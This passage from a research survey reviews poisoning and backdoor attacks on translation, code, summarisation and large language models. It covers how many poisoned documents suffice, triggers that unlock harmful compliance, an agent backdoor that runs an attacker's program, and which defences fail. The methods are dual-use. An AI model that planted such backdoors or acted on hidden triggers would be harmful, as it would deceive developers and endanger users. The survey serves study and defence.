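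This means the attacker doesn't have to act twice, a requirement that limits most backdoor attacks. Sheng and colleagues advise choosing a trigger that is rare in normal text, so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident. Xu and colleagues instead intend for ordinary users to set it off, as anyone who translates a news story about refugees will do.

To test whether poisoned text would survive collection, the researchers downloaded 48 pairs of German and English pages from the UN Refugee Agency and added poisoned sentence pairs to their copies. They made each poisoned pair from a real translation by changing only the words under attack. They then ran the software behind one of the largest public translation datasets, with a strict quality filter. The filter accepted 35.2% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 42.3% of the original pairs. It checks whether two sentences look like good translations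 of each other, and changing one word leaves most of the translation intact. The experiment starts with pages that a crawler has already saved, so it does not show how easily an attacker could get poisoned pages crawled.

Just 32 poisoned pairs in a training set of about 200,000 made the attack succeed at least 65% of the time, counting only exact copies of the malicious translation. For this test, the researchers removed all correct translations of the phrase from the training data. When they put 16 back, the attacker needed about twice as many poisoned pairs to reach the same success rate against "immigrant".

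They also attacked the design that won a major translation competition in 2019, training it from scratch on 29.6 million pairs, including 6,356 correct translations of "immigrant".

| Poisoned pairs | Attack success | BLEU on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 96.4% | 40.6 |

The attacker succeeded most of the time with fewer poisoned examples than correct ones. The poisoned examples made up about 0.014% of the training set. The two experiments differ in more than size, because the large training set contained thousands of competing translations and the small one contained none. They therefore don't show that a training set 150 times as large needs about 100 times as much poison. Even a huge dataset would contain few competing translations of a name that has only just entered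 the news.

The timing of the poisoning also mattered. If a system was first trained on poisoned data, further training on clean data that included the phrase nearly eliminated the malicious translation, leaving an average success rate of at most 3%. But adding just 32 poisoned pairs to the further training of the competition winner, whose original training was clean, gave a success rate near 80%. Developers therefore benefit most from checking the last dataset, which is usually the smallest.

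### Smuggling a word through back-translation

Xu and colleagues needed pairs of sentences in two languages, but Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, poisoned text in only one. Developers collect such single-language text in larger amounts and with less care. To improve a German–English system, they often use back-translation, in which they take English text from the web, have a second system translate it into German, and train on the resulting pairs.

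Suppose an attacker wants the system to call Albert Einstein "dopey". She can publish English sentences about "dopey Albert Einstein", but the developer's second system will normally translate "dopey" into German too. The final system then learns to write "dopey" when the German contains an equivalent word, which is correct translation.

However, translation systems sometimes leave words out. The attacker can run her sentences through a public translator and keep only those whose translations omit "dopey". Each becomes a training pair in which the English insults Einstein but the German only mentions him. Few sentences pass this test, so she can have a language model write more around the part that caused the omission. Wang and colleagues call this a smuggling attack, and the version without the test an injection attack.

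They tested both with 1,024 poisoned sentences. In a small training set, with 200,000 translated pairs and as many English sentences, simple injection often worked well enough:

| Target and added word | Injection | Smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| dopey Albert Einstein | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| madman Van Gogh | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| wholesome cigarette | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| flat earth | 2.6% | 40.1% |

Smuggling made a big difference only for "flat earth", where both words were common and the system had seen many correct translations. Its advantage over injection was larger with a training set of 5 million translated pairs and 5 million English sentences. With that larger set, injection put "dopey" in front of Einstein only 0.7% of the time, while smuggling remained highly effective. The poison made up 0.02% of the English text, and the poisoned system scored 33.5 BLEU on ordinary text, against 33.1 for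 the clean system. The attack worked almost as well when the researchers chose the sentences with Google Translate instead of the developer's own system.

This attack has no real equivalent for classifiers. It depends on a mistake that one generator makes while preparing training data for another, and the poisoned sentence need not contain anything more suspicious than a rude adjective.

### Insecure code

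Generated text can also do harm when it looks normal. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) poisoned systems that suggest the next piece of code to a programmer. In their main example, the programmer has to choose an encryption mode. One mode, ECB, encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks look identical after encryption and reveal patterns in the original. Using ECB is a well-known mistake that programmers still make.

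The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 on files from 2,800 popular public code repositories. For each kind of bad suggestion, they inserted a line with the insecure choice into ordinary files and added at least 800 of these poisoned files to the training data. The system never suggested ECB first as an encryption mode before the attack, but did so 100% of the time afterwards. The rate for an outdated secure-connection protocol rose from 2.2% to 90.5%. The overall accuracy of the system's top five suggestions stayed at about 92.7%.

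The attack's success varied with the model's design. Against Pythia, an older kind of code completer, ECB never became the first suggestion, but the outdated protocol did 39.5% of the time.

The researchers also tried to target a single project. They paired the insecure choice with text typical of that project's files, such as its name in a comment, and paired the secure choice with files that lacked that text. With poisoned data, ECB became GPT-2's first suggestion in 49.5% of targeted cases, but also in 22.0% of other cases. Targeting was much more precise when the attacker could train the finished model directly, with rates of 73.6% and 0.3%. An outsider who can only contribute files would therefore probably affect many people outside the target project, which also makes discovery more likely.

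Here too the victim supplies the trigger, by reaching the line where she must choose an encryption mode. The experiment does not measure how often programmers would accept the model's suggestion.

### Slanted summaries

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, went further and looked for outputs that are both correct and useful to the attacker. Their example is a news summariser that behaves normally unless an article mentions a certain politician or company, in which case it writes an accurate but flattering summary.

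They point out that a backdoor cannot change an ordinary classifier's correct label without causing an error. If a film review is negative, "negative" is the only correct label. But an article has many acceptable summaries, some more favorable than others, so an attacker can influence which one the system produces without causing anything a developer would count as an error. Here, moving from classifiers to generators makes the problem worse than the original argument suggests.

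Poisoned examples for this attack are hard to produce because someone would have to write a flattering summary of every article. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead used a second network to score the summariser's output during training. For a positive slant, they used a sentiment classifier and added its error to the training loss.

The difficulty is that training needs gradients, and picking a definite word breaks the chain of calculations through which they pass. The researchers got round this with "pseudo-words". At each position t, the summariser gives every word v a probability p_t(v), and the classifier represents each word by a list of numbers w(v). A pseudo-word is the average of these lists, weighted by the probabilities:

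e_t = Σ p_t(v) · w(v)

If the summariser gives "praised" a probability of 0.6 and "criticised" 0.4, the classifier receives a blend of the two. Training can then calculate how a slightly higher probability for "praised" would affect the sentiment and adjust the summariser accordingly. Because the summariser is also trained on its normal task, it learns to use positive words that fit the article instead of inserting the same compliment everywhere.

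Across summarisation, translation and text generation, the attack raised scores on the attacker's goal by 20–30%, while BLEU and ROUGE, a similar overlap measure for summaries, stayed largely the same. The main method requires control over training, so a dishonest supplier is a more plausible attacker than a stranger who runs a website. The researchers also found that the slant could pass to other systems through poisoned training data or a poisoned starting model.

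### Finding the trigger

Sun and colleagues tried to detect triggers while the system was in use. They expected that removing a trigger would change the output far more than removing an ordinary word. The defender deletes each word of the input in turn, runs the system again and measures the change in the output, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one version into the other. If the largest change exceeds a threshold, the defender treats the word whose removal caused it as a trigger and uses the output produced without that word.

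A test included for comparison ignores the output and measures how much the perplexity of the input changes when each word is deleted in turn. The table gives the results for models trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked pairs. A false alarm means that the defence mistook a clean word for a trigger.

| Data | Change in output: triggers found | Change in output: false alarms | Change in perplexity: triggers found | Change in perplexity: false alarms |
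|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT | 97.2% | 1.2% | 97.4% | 0.9% |
| WMT | 98.3% | 6.9% | 99.1% | 4.1% |
| Dialogue | 70.6% | 14.0% | 78.9% | 4.1% |

The perplexity test did better in every case, which slightly weakens the case for the main idea. This suggests that the triggers were easy to find mainly because strings like "cf" look out of place. The perplexity test would probably miss an ordinary trigger like "immigrant", and only a test based on the output has much chance of finding one.

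False alarms do a lot of harm because nearly all real inputs are clean. On WMT, the backdoor lowered BLEU on clean sentences by 0.4 points, from 27.3 to 26.9. Defending with the output test lowered it by another 1.75 points, to 25.15.

In dialogue, averaging each word's effect over a collection of inputs raised the share of triggers found from 70.6% to 79.9% and cut false alarms from 14.0% to 7.9%. However, the researchers computed these averages and tuned the thresholds on a collection in which half the inputs contained triggers. A real defender would rarely have such a collection.

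They also compared three kinds of inserted trigger, using a combination of the single-input and whole-collection tests:

| Trigger | IWSLT: attack BLEU | IWSLT: found | IWSLT: false alarms | Dialogue: attack BLEU | Dialogue: found | Dialogue: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 93.28 | 98.9% | 0.2% | 4.13 | 84.5% | 2.5% |
| Punctuation or symbol | 83.27 | 96.2% | 1.9% | 1.05 | 98.3% | 5.1% |
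| Offensive word | 74.71 | 94.5% | 3.7% | 2.08 | 95.6% | 2.8% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that rare strings make the strongest attack but are also the easiest to defend against. This is true for translation, but in dialogue the defence missed rare strings most often, so the trade-off does not seem general.

### The one-to-many problem

Dialogue is harder to defend because one input can have many good outputs with different meanings. A chatbot asked for a name might answer "David", then "John" after the defender deletes a harmless word from the question. The output changes completely even though neither answer is wrong. Translation has less of this problem because good translations of the same sentence share a meaning. This probably explains much of the difference between the false alarm rates of 1.2% on IWSLT and 14.0% in dialogue.

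In the 2023 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues address this with backward probability, the probability of the input given the output. It requires a second model that works in reverse and predicts the question from the answer. For an input x and an output y, the reverse model computes

log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | y, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the input. Both "David" and "John" make it fairly likely that someone asked for a name, so swapping one for the other barely changes the result. "You are attacked." gives the reverse model no clue to the sentence that someone wanted translated. If deleting "cf" replaces that output with a real translation, the rest of the input suddenly becomes much more probable, and the defender has found the trigger.

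The reverse model must be trained on clean data, because one trained on the poisoned pairs could learn to connect the malicious output with the trigger. A developer who can reliably identify enough clean data for this could also use it to retrain the system, although a reverse model might need less of it. The researchers tested this defence with one attacked pair for every two clean ones. This proportion is high, and a backdoor learned from far fewer attacked pairs might behave less consistently and be harder to detect.

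The method may also succeed with inserted strings partly because a reverse model trained without "cf" assigns low probability to any input containing it, whatever the output. To that extent, the score duplicates the perplexity test.

Backward probability should work best when the malicious output has nothing to do with the input. The offensive film replies were real answers to the same lines, so they still contain some information about those lines. A flattering summary contains nearly as much information about its article as a neutral one, and "stop refugees" differs from the correct translation by one word. These attacks would probably change the score very little, but nobody tested this.

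The alternative is to deal with the poison during training, which also had drawbacks. Wang and colleagues repeated the trusted translations more often in the training data. With the small training set, this gave partial protection but lowered the BLEU score by more than 2 points. With the large one, the smuggling attack still succeeded 43% of the time. Schuster and colleagues tried two methods for finding poisoned files by their effect on the network's internal values. For the ECB attack on GPT-2, one caught 86% of the poisoned files but also flagged 81% of the clean ones, even though the researchers had given it some of the attacker's files to learn from.

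Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose testing a finished model from the outside to see whether it slants its output when particular names appear. The tester does not need to know which slant the attacker chose, but does need a list of names to try.

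## Experiments with poisoned large language models

The systems in those experiments learned one task, usually in a single round of training. A large language model goes through pretraining and then several rounds of post-training. This gives an attacker more stages at which to insert poisoned data, but a backdoor planted early must survive everything the developer does afterwards.

By early 2025, several studies had tested poisoning and backdoors in language models. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that about 100 poisoned post-training examples were enough to make a model treat a word or phrase of the attacker's choice as negative. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted several kinds of backdoor by controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data. In *Medical large language models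 are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced only 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models repeated more medical errors but scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. For *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, including one that depended on the date, to test whether safety training would remove them. The backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models.

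Wan and colleagues counted poisoned examples, whereas the two pretraining studies gave percentages, and the difference matters for large models. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, which few outsiders could get into the data. An attack that needs a fixed percentage therefore becomes harder as training data grow, but one that needs a fixed number of documents does not, and a larger collection has more places to insert them.

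### 250 poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model read about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computation, so the smallest read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double their usual number of tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

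Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They could not have done that with a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will give such answers anyway.

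Each model continued 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, and the attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised perplexity. Perplexity is a poor test of most attacks on generators, but it suits this one because the attacker wanted the model to produce gibberish. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

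A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. For the 13-billion-weight model the share of poison was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data. The attack kept working as this share fell by a factor of about 22, to a level about 600 times smaller than the 0.1% that Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used. Their study could not have revealed this because they trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the number and percentage of poisoned documents always rose together.

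"Near-constant" is slightly more precise than these runs alone can support. They tested only three counts, so the number of poisoned documents needed could have risen undetected from just over 100 for the smallest model to just under 250 for the largest. The runs rule out proportional growth, which would have required more than 2,000 documents for the largest model. The training curves also suggest that any growth was small, because models of different sizes learned the backdoor after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500.

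### Adding clean data to the same model

In the main experiment, larger models were also trained on more clean text. The extra text could have diluted the poison while the larger models needed fewer examples to learn from, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the data are one check on this, and Souly and colleagues ran several others that kept model size fixed.

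The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published copies from many points in its training, and resumed training from the halfway point. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into one batch, the group of examples it processes before each update of its weights. This may be because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates. An attacker who scatters documents across the web would rarely face this problem.

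The poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on eight standard tests of ability. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor, as was also true of the stop-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues.

For post-training, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5, which they trained through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. A formula fitted to those results is

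success ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. With no poison, the exponent is 1 and success is close to zero. Each added example shrinks the exponent, which moves success towards 1. According to the formula, 80% success takes 32 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and 37 out of 100,000, an increase of about 17% for a hundredfold larger dataset. Both numbers are lower than the measured 50 to 90, probably because the published constants are rounded, but rounding the 0.9 does not affect the 17%. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

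The number of poisoned examples needed still depends on how the developer trains the model. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, lowering GPT-3.5's learning rate (which sets the size of each update) by a factor of 16 raised the number from 20 to 90. The attack's success also depends on the order of the examples. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's training, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

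Clean data probably made so little difference because almost none of it contradicted the poison. The triggers were strings that ordinary documents do not contain, so the model never saw them followed by normal text. When Xu and colleagues attacked the translation of "immigrant", by contrast, adding 16 correct translations roughly doubled the poison needed. Likewise, in Peinemann and colleagues' one-poison theorem, dataset size stops mattering only when the clean data have no component in the attacker's direction. The evidence that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough is therefore good for rare triggers, but it would be risky to assume the same for a word that appears in millions of harmless documents.

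### A backdoor in an agent

All of these backdoors changed only what a model wrote. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data alone could lead an agent to issue a harmful command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. This post-training had three stages: more than 140,000 example replies, 9,369 pairs of replies with one marked as safer, and 200 practice tasks whose results a program could check.

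The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The ordinary-string trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, so a user could set off the backdoor by mentioning one of the company's files. The rare-string trigger was a sequence of unusual characters that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table shows results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

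| Weights | Ordinary trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger: single try | Rare trigger: at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers prefer the 32-try figure because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning holds when an attacker targets a whole company, but the single-try figure better describes the risk to one user making one request.

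As in the prompt injection competition, some requests were much more vulnerable than others. With the rare trigger, 1.8% of tries succeeded, and 10.5% of requests had at least one success. If every try had had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of requests would have had at least one. With the ordinary trigger, half of all tries succeeded, but about 7% of requests never produced the command.

Clean models given the same requests never produced it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After pretraining, the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5% and the largest clean model 58.3%. The ordinary trigger also worked with file paths that were not in the poisoned data, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths.

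However, the researchers tested the two triggers on different kinds of request, so the experiment does not show that ordinary triggers are inherently stronger. They put the ordinary trigger in requests to set up a computer, where downloading a program is a natural step. They added the rare trigger to unrelated jobs such as checking files, and had removed requests that involved downloads. The models never produced the command on a set of general command-line tasks, but the reported controls do not include setup requests without the company's name, so some of the 92.7% might come from the type of request rather than the name.

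Hu and colleagues also judged success by searching the agent's output for the command. A language model that checked a sample of these outputs predicted that 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger would work, and 93.7% of those produced with the rare one. These results are good evidence that the agent would issue the command, but the experiment did not include the sandboxes or approval steps that might stop a real agent from running it.

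### Fixed count against percentage

These results appear at first to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues tried 250 poisoned documents in five runs across all three model sizes, and every run scored 0.0%, even with 32 tries per request.

The documents in this study were much shorter, though, at roughly 200 tokens each, since 2,500 of them made up 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. The failed runs therefore used about 50,000 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in the successful gibberish attacks. The closest match in tokens is the run with 2,500 documents, the lowest rate at which the backdoor still worked. With the rare trigger and the largest model, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single tries. It never produced the command without the trigger.

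Similar amounts of poison thoroughly broke a 13-billion-weight model's text but produced only a faint backdoor in the agent. This is presumably partly because gibberish is much easier to learn than one exact command in the right circumstances. In the translation experiments, too, the easiest backdoors to plant were those with a fixed output unrelated to the input. The agent's backdoor also had to survive post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured theirs straight after pretraining.

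These findings mean that 250 is not a general safety threshold. They don't contradict the claim about fixed counts, which concerns how the number of documents needed changes with dataset size when the attack stays the same. The content of the documents can matter far more than their number. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison, at the same rate and with the same ordinary trigger. The better one gave the 92.7% in the table, and the other gave 3.2%.

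The low-rate runs don't show whether the count or the percentage matters more for an agent. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate in 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Neither a fixed count nor a fixed percentage explains that pattern. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results can vary widely between runs. In the main experiment with the rare trigger, three runs of the middle-sized model that differed only in their random starting point ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%. The middle-sized model trained with 50,000 documents had a higher success rate than all three of those runs, which used about ten times as many documents.

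For an attacker who can only publish web pages, the number of poisoned pages is still a more useful measure than their share of the training data, because she controls how many pages she writes but not how much other text a developer collects. Whether her pages enter the training data is a separate question.

### The effect of model size

In the agent experiment, success rose with each increase in model size. The increase from the middle size to the largest was convincing because, with the ordinary trigger, the worst run of the 4-billion-weight model scored 87.9%, while the best run of the middle size scored 83.5%. The two smaller sizes overlapped, with ranges of 0.5–30.6% and 24.4–83.5%.

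Souly and colleagues found no such rise, but they could hardly have detected one because the perplexity of their poisoned models was far above the threshold for success at every size. They also increased the amount of clean data with model size, whereas Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. Both results would be expected if larger models learn more from each poisoned example and additional clean data slightly weakens the poison's effect.

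Other results conflict more directly. Wan and colleagues found larger models more susceptible, as did another study that Souly and colleagues cite. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) mentions two studies in which models of different sizes were about equally susceptible at the same poisoning rate. The results may differ because the attacks differ in difficulty. A model has to reproduce the agent's command exactly, in a conversation format that did not occur in its pretraining data, and a model with 0.6 billion weights may do this less reliably. Size would matter less for a backdoor that only makes replies more negative.

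If that is right, part of the trend reflects general ability rather than a special weakness to poison. Developers would still face the problem, because they make models larger to gain ability. But it would also mean that the trend should level off once models can easily perform the attacker's task, so it can't simply be extended to models hundreds of times larger.

### Why some backdoors survive post-training

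Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but they ran a small simulation with the language-switching backdoor. They trained poisoned models on examples of German questions answered in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. This training directly opposed the attacker's chosen behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would only choose such examples by luck.

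In the agent experiment, by contrast, clean post-training hardly weakened the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's 32-try success rate was 92.0% after the example replies, 91.3% after the preference pairs and 92.7% after the practice tasks. Before any post-training, the rate had averaged only 30.2%. The example replies taught the model to act as an agent, which enabled it to carry out what it had learned from the poison. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss most of the danger.

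Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, found nearly the opposite. They used poisoned example replies to plant a backdoor in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, so that adding the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to a harmful request made the model comply. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusals in the training data (2%) gave a success rate above 90%, in line with the counts that Souly and colleagues found for post-training. When the researchers then trained the models on clean preference pairs, in which one of two replies is marked as better, the success rate fell to nearly zero in all four.

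The experiments tested two kinds of preference training. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The second method, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to score replies, then trains the language model to earn high scores. Both methods removed the visible backdoor.

The researchers argue that the backdoor was deactivated, not eliminated, because a second round of poisoning could bring it back. For the smallest model, poisoning only the preference pairs, at 1.5%, gave a 92.8% success rate, whereas poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. They describe these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different datasets, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 22 examples, so the comparison doesn't show that an attacker with a fixed number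 of examples should split them.

The results with a reward model are better evidence for a hidden trace. In Llama-3 8B, the trigger made replies noticeably more harmful only when the researchers had poisoned both the example replies and the preference pairs used for the reward model. But when they added a round of clean direct preference optimisation between those two stages, poisoning the reward model no longer restored the backdoor. Some clean training therefore seems to remove enough of the trace to stop this attack.

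Both studies used preference pairs from the same public collection, in which people had chosen the more harmless of two replies, so the quality of the pairs is unlikely to explain why one backdoor disappeared and the other survived. The backdoors' different behaviour is a more likely explanation. Sanderson and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, and pairs that favour harmless replies train against such compliance, with or without the trigger. The agent's backdoor made it issue a command in response to an innocent request, which nothing in a collection of conversations about harmful topics discourages.

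Other results also fit this pattern. According to Souly and colleagues, the gibberish backdoors of Zhang, Rando and colleagues survived post-training, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Fendley and colleagues cite a study in which RLHF greatly weakened an attack on instruction data. But the backdoors of Hubinger and colleagues survived post-training that included RLHF, and they persisted most in large models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The match between the backdoor and the training data therefore probably does not fully explain which backdoors survive.

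The two experiments also differed in ways that could have strengthened or weakened the preference training:

- Hu and colleagues inserted roughly 500,000 poisoned documents during pretraining, whereas Sanderson and colleagues used at most a few hundred poisoned examples in the stage just before preference training.
- In their direct preference optimisation, Sanderson and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high and a weaker penalty for moving away from the earlier model, so each update could change more.

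Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training the poisoned agent on preference pairs that reject downloads from unknown websites. If the backdoor disappeared, the content of the pairs would be the main cause. If it survived, the amount of poison or the strength of the training would be a more likely cause.

### What poisoning studies usually omit

These disagreements are hard to resolve partly because few studies follow a backdoor through a model's later training. Fendley and colleagues found 65 papers on poisoning language models. Of these, 35 addressed whether an attack survives defences, and 28 addressed how its success depends on the amount of poison. Only 23 addressed further training, and only 20 addressed whether the attack still works when the model is applied to a new task.

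The counts include only papers that contribute to a topic, so some of the others may contain a minor test. Even so, roughly two thirds of the papers apparently include little about further training, although developers of language models nearly always train a pretrained model again before releasing it. A high success rate straight after poisoning shows how well a model can learn the attacker's behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence of how the released model will behave.

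Tests of further training have had mixed results. The review describes three attacks that further training weakened or removed, including one triggered by future news headlines, and cites eleven papers in which it did not protect reliably. Some attackers designed their poison to survive further training, while in other cases survival was a side effect of a strong backdoor. An average persistence rate across these papers would therefore mean very little.

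Studies of poisoning also differ in how much power they assume the attacker has. Fendley and colleagues recommend calling attacks that change only the data "data poisoning" and those in which the attacker controls training "model poisoning". They add that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets her tune the attack in advance. Other papers do not state whether she knows what task the model will perform. The experiments by Hubinger and colleagues show how well a backdoor can survive once it is present, but not whether an outsider could have put it there.

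Souly and colleagues point out that studies also tend to report the percentage of poisoned examples without the number. A rate of 1% could mean ten examples or a million. The review dates from June 2025, before the two large pretraining experiments, which report both figures.

Nearly all the attacks in the review add or replace text. The review found almost no work on poisoning by deletion, in which an attacker removes passages or whole documents from the training data. Such an attack would leave no suspicious document for a developer to find.

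### What remains unknown about frontier systems

The largest model poisoned from the start of pretraining in these experiments had 13 billion weights, and the largest agent had 4 billion. Hu and colleagues note that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger, and expect them to be at least as vulnerable because attack success kept rising with model size in their tests. That is a plausible guess, but it extrapolates from only three sizes.

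Frontier developers also filter their data, whereas in both pretraining experiments the researchers put the poison directly into data that were ready for training. This difference matters most for the gibberish attack, because a simple quality filter should catch a document with hundreds of random tokens. The agent's poison was mostly readable text, which would be harder to filter out. If a filter removed nine in ten poisoned documents and was equally likely to remove any of them, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to publish about 2,500. Neither study measured what share would get through a developer's filters.

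Many developers also add a stage late in pretraining in which more of the training text is carefully chosen. Nobody knows how this affects backdoors like those Hu and colleagues planted. In the Pythia experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had arranged the poison. A long final stage might therefore weaken such backdoors, but a few poisoned documents in that stage could do more damage than the same documents earlier in training.

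The backdoors were simple: gibberish, a change of language, compliance after a fixed phrase, and one fixed command. An attacker might prefer an agent that adds a different, subtle flaw to each program it writes. Schuster and colleagues had already made code completers suggest particular insecure settings, but a flaw tailored to each program would be much harder to teach. Souly and colleagues do not settle whether more complex behaviour requires more poison, but the weak results for the agent at low poisoning rates suggest it might.

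These gaps remain in large part because the experiments are expensive. Pretraining one of the 4-billion-weight models took 4.5 days on 16 high-end processors, and the researchers had to limit their tests of low poisoning rates to single runs. Repeating such an experiment several times at frontier scale would mean training several very expensive models that developers could not sell. At lower cost, developers could poison a series of smaller models, using their own filters and full post-training, and publish how the number of poisoned documents needed changes with model size.

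## Tests of defences

Tests of defences are harder to trust than tests of attacks. One working attack proves that a system is vulnerable, but a defence that stops every attack in a test may still fail against another, as has happened many times with image classifiers.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all claiming to withstand an attacker who knows everything about the network. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient, which stopped standard attacks from finding adversarial examples but did not remove them. Some of these defences passed the image through a clean-up step with no usable gradient, while others added randomness or made the computation so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous.

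Getting round these defences was fairly simple. A clean-up step g barely changes the image, so g(x) ≈ x and its derivative is close to 1. The attacker runs the whole defence to get the output, but calculates the gradient as if the clean-up step did nothing. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Attacks of this kind cut the accuracy of six of the seven defences, used on their own, to 9% or less, and that of the seventh to 55%. The other two defences, which trained the network on adversarial examples, kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

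Bad tests often produce implausible results. An attack that takes one large step should not succeed more often than one that takes many small steps. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, because she can replace it with a picture of something else. If the results contradict either expectation, the attack is probably flawed.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences, almost all tested this way, and got past every one with known tools. The original tests had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

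One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the gradient is of little use to an attacker. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 network with this defence. The network's accuracy was 18.5% under a standard set of attacks and 7.4% after more attempts. An attack designed for the defence reduced the accuracy of a different network of the same type to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because someone has to work out where each defence is weak.

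Defences for language models have had the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found rates near zero.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples made against itself. The developer looks for the weights θ that

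minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y; θ) ]

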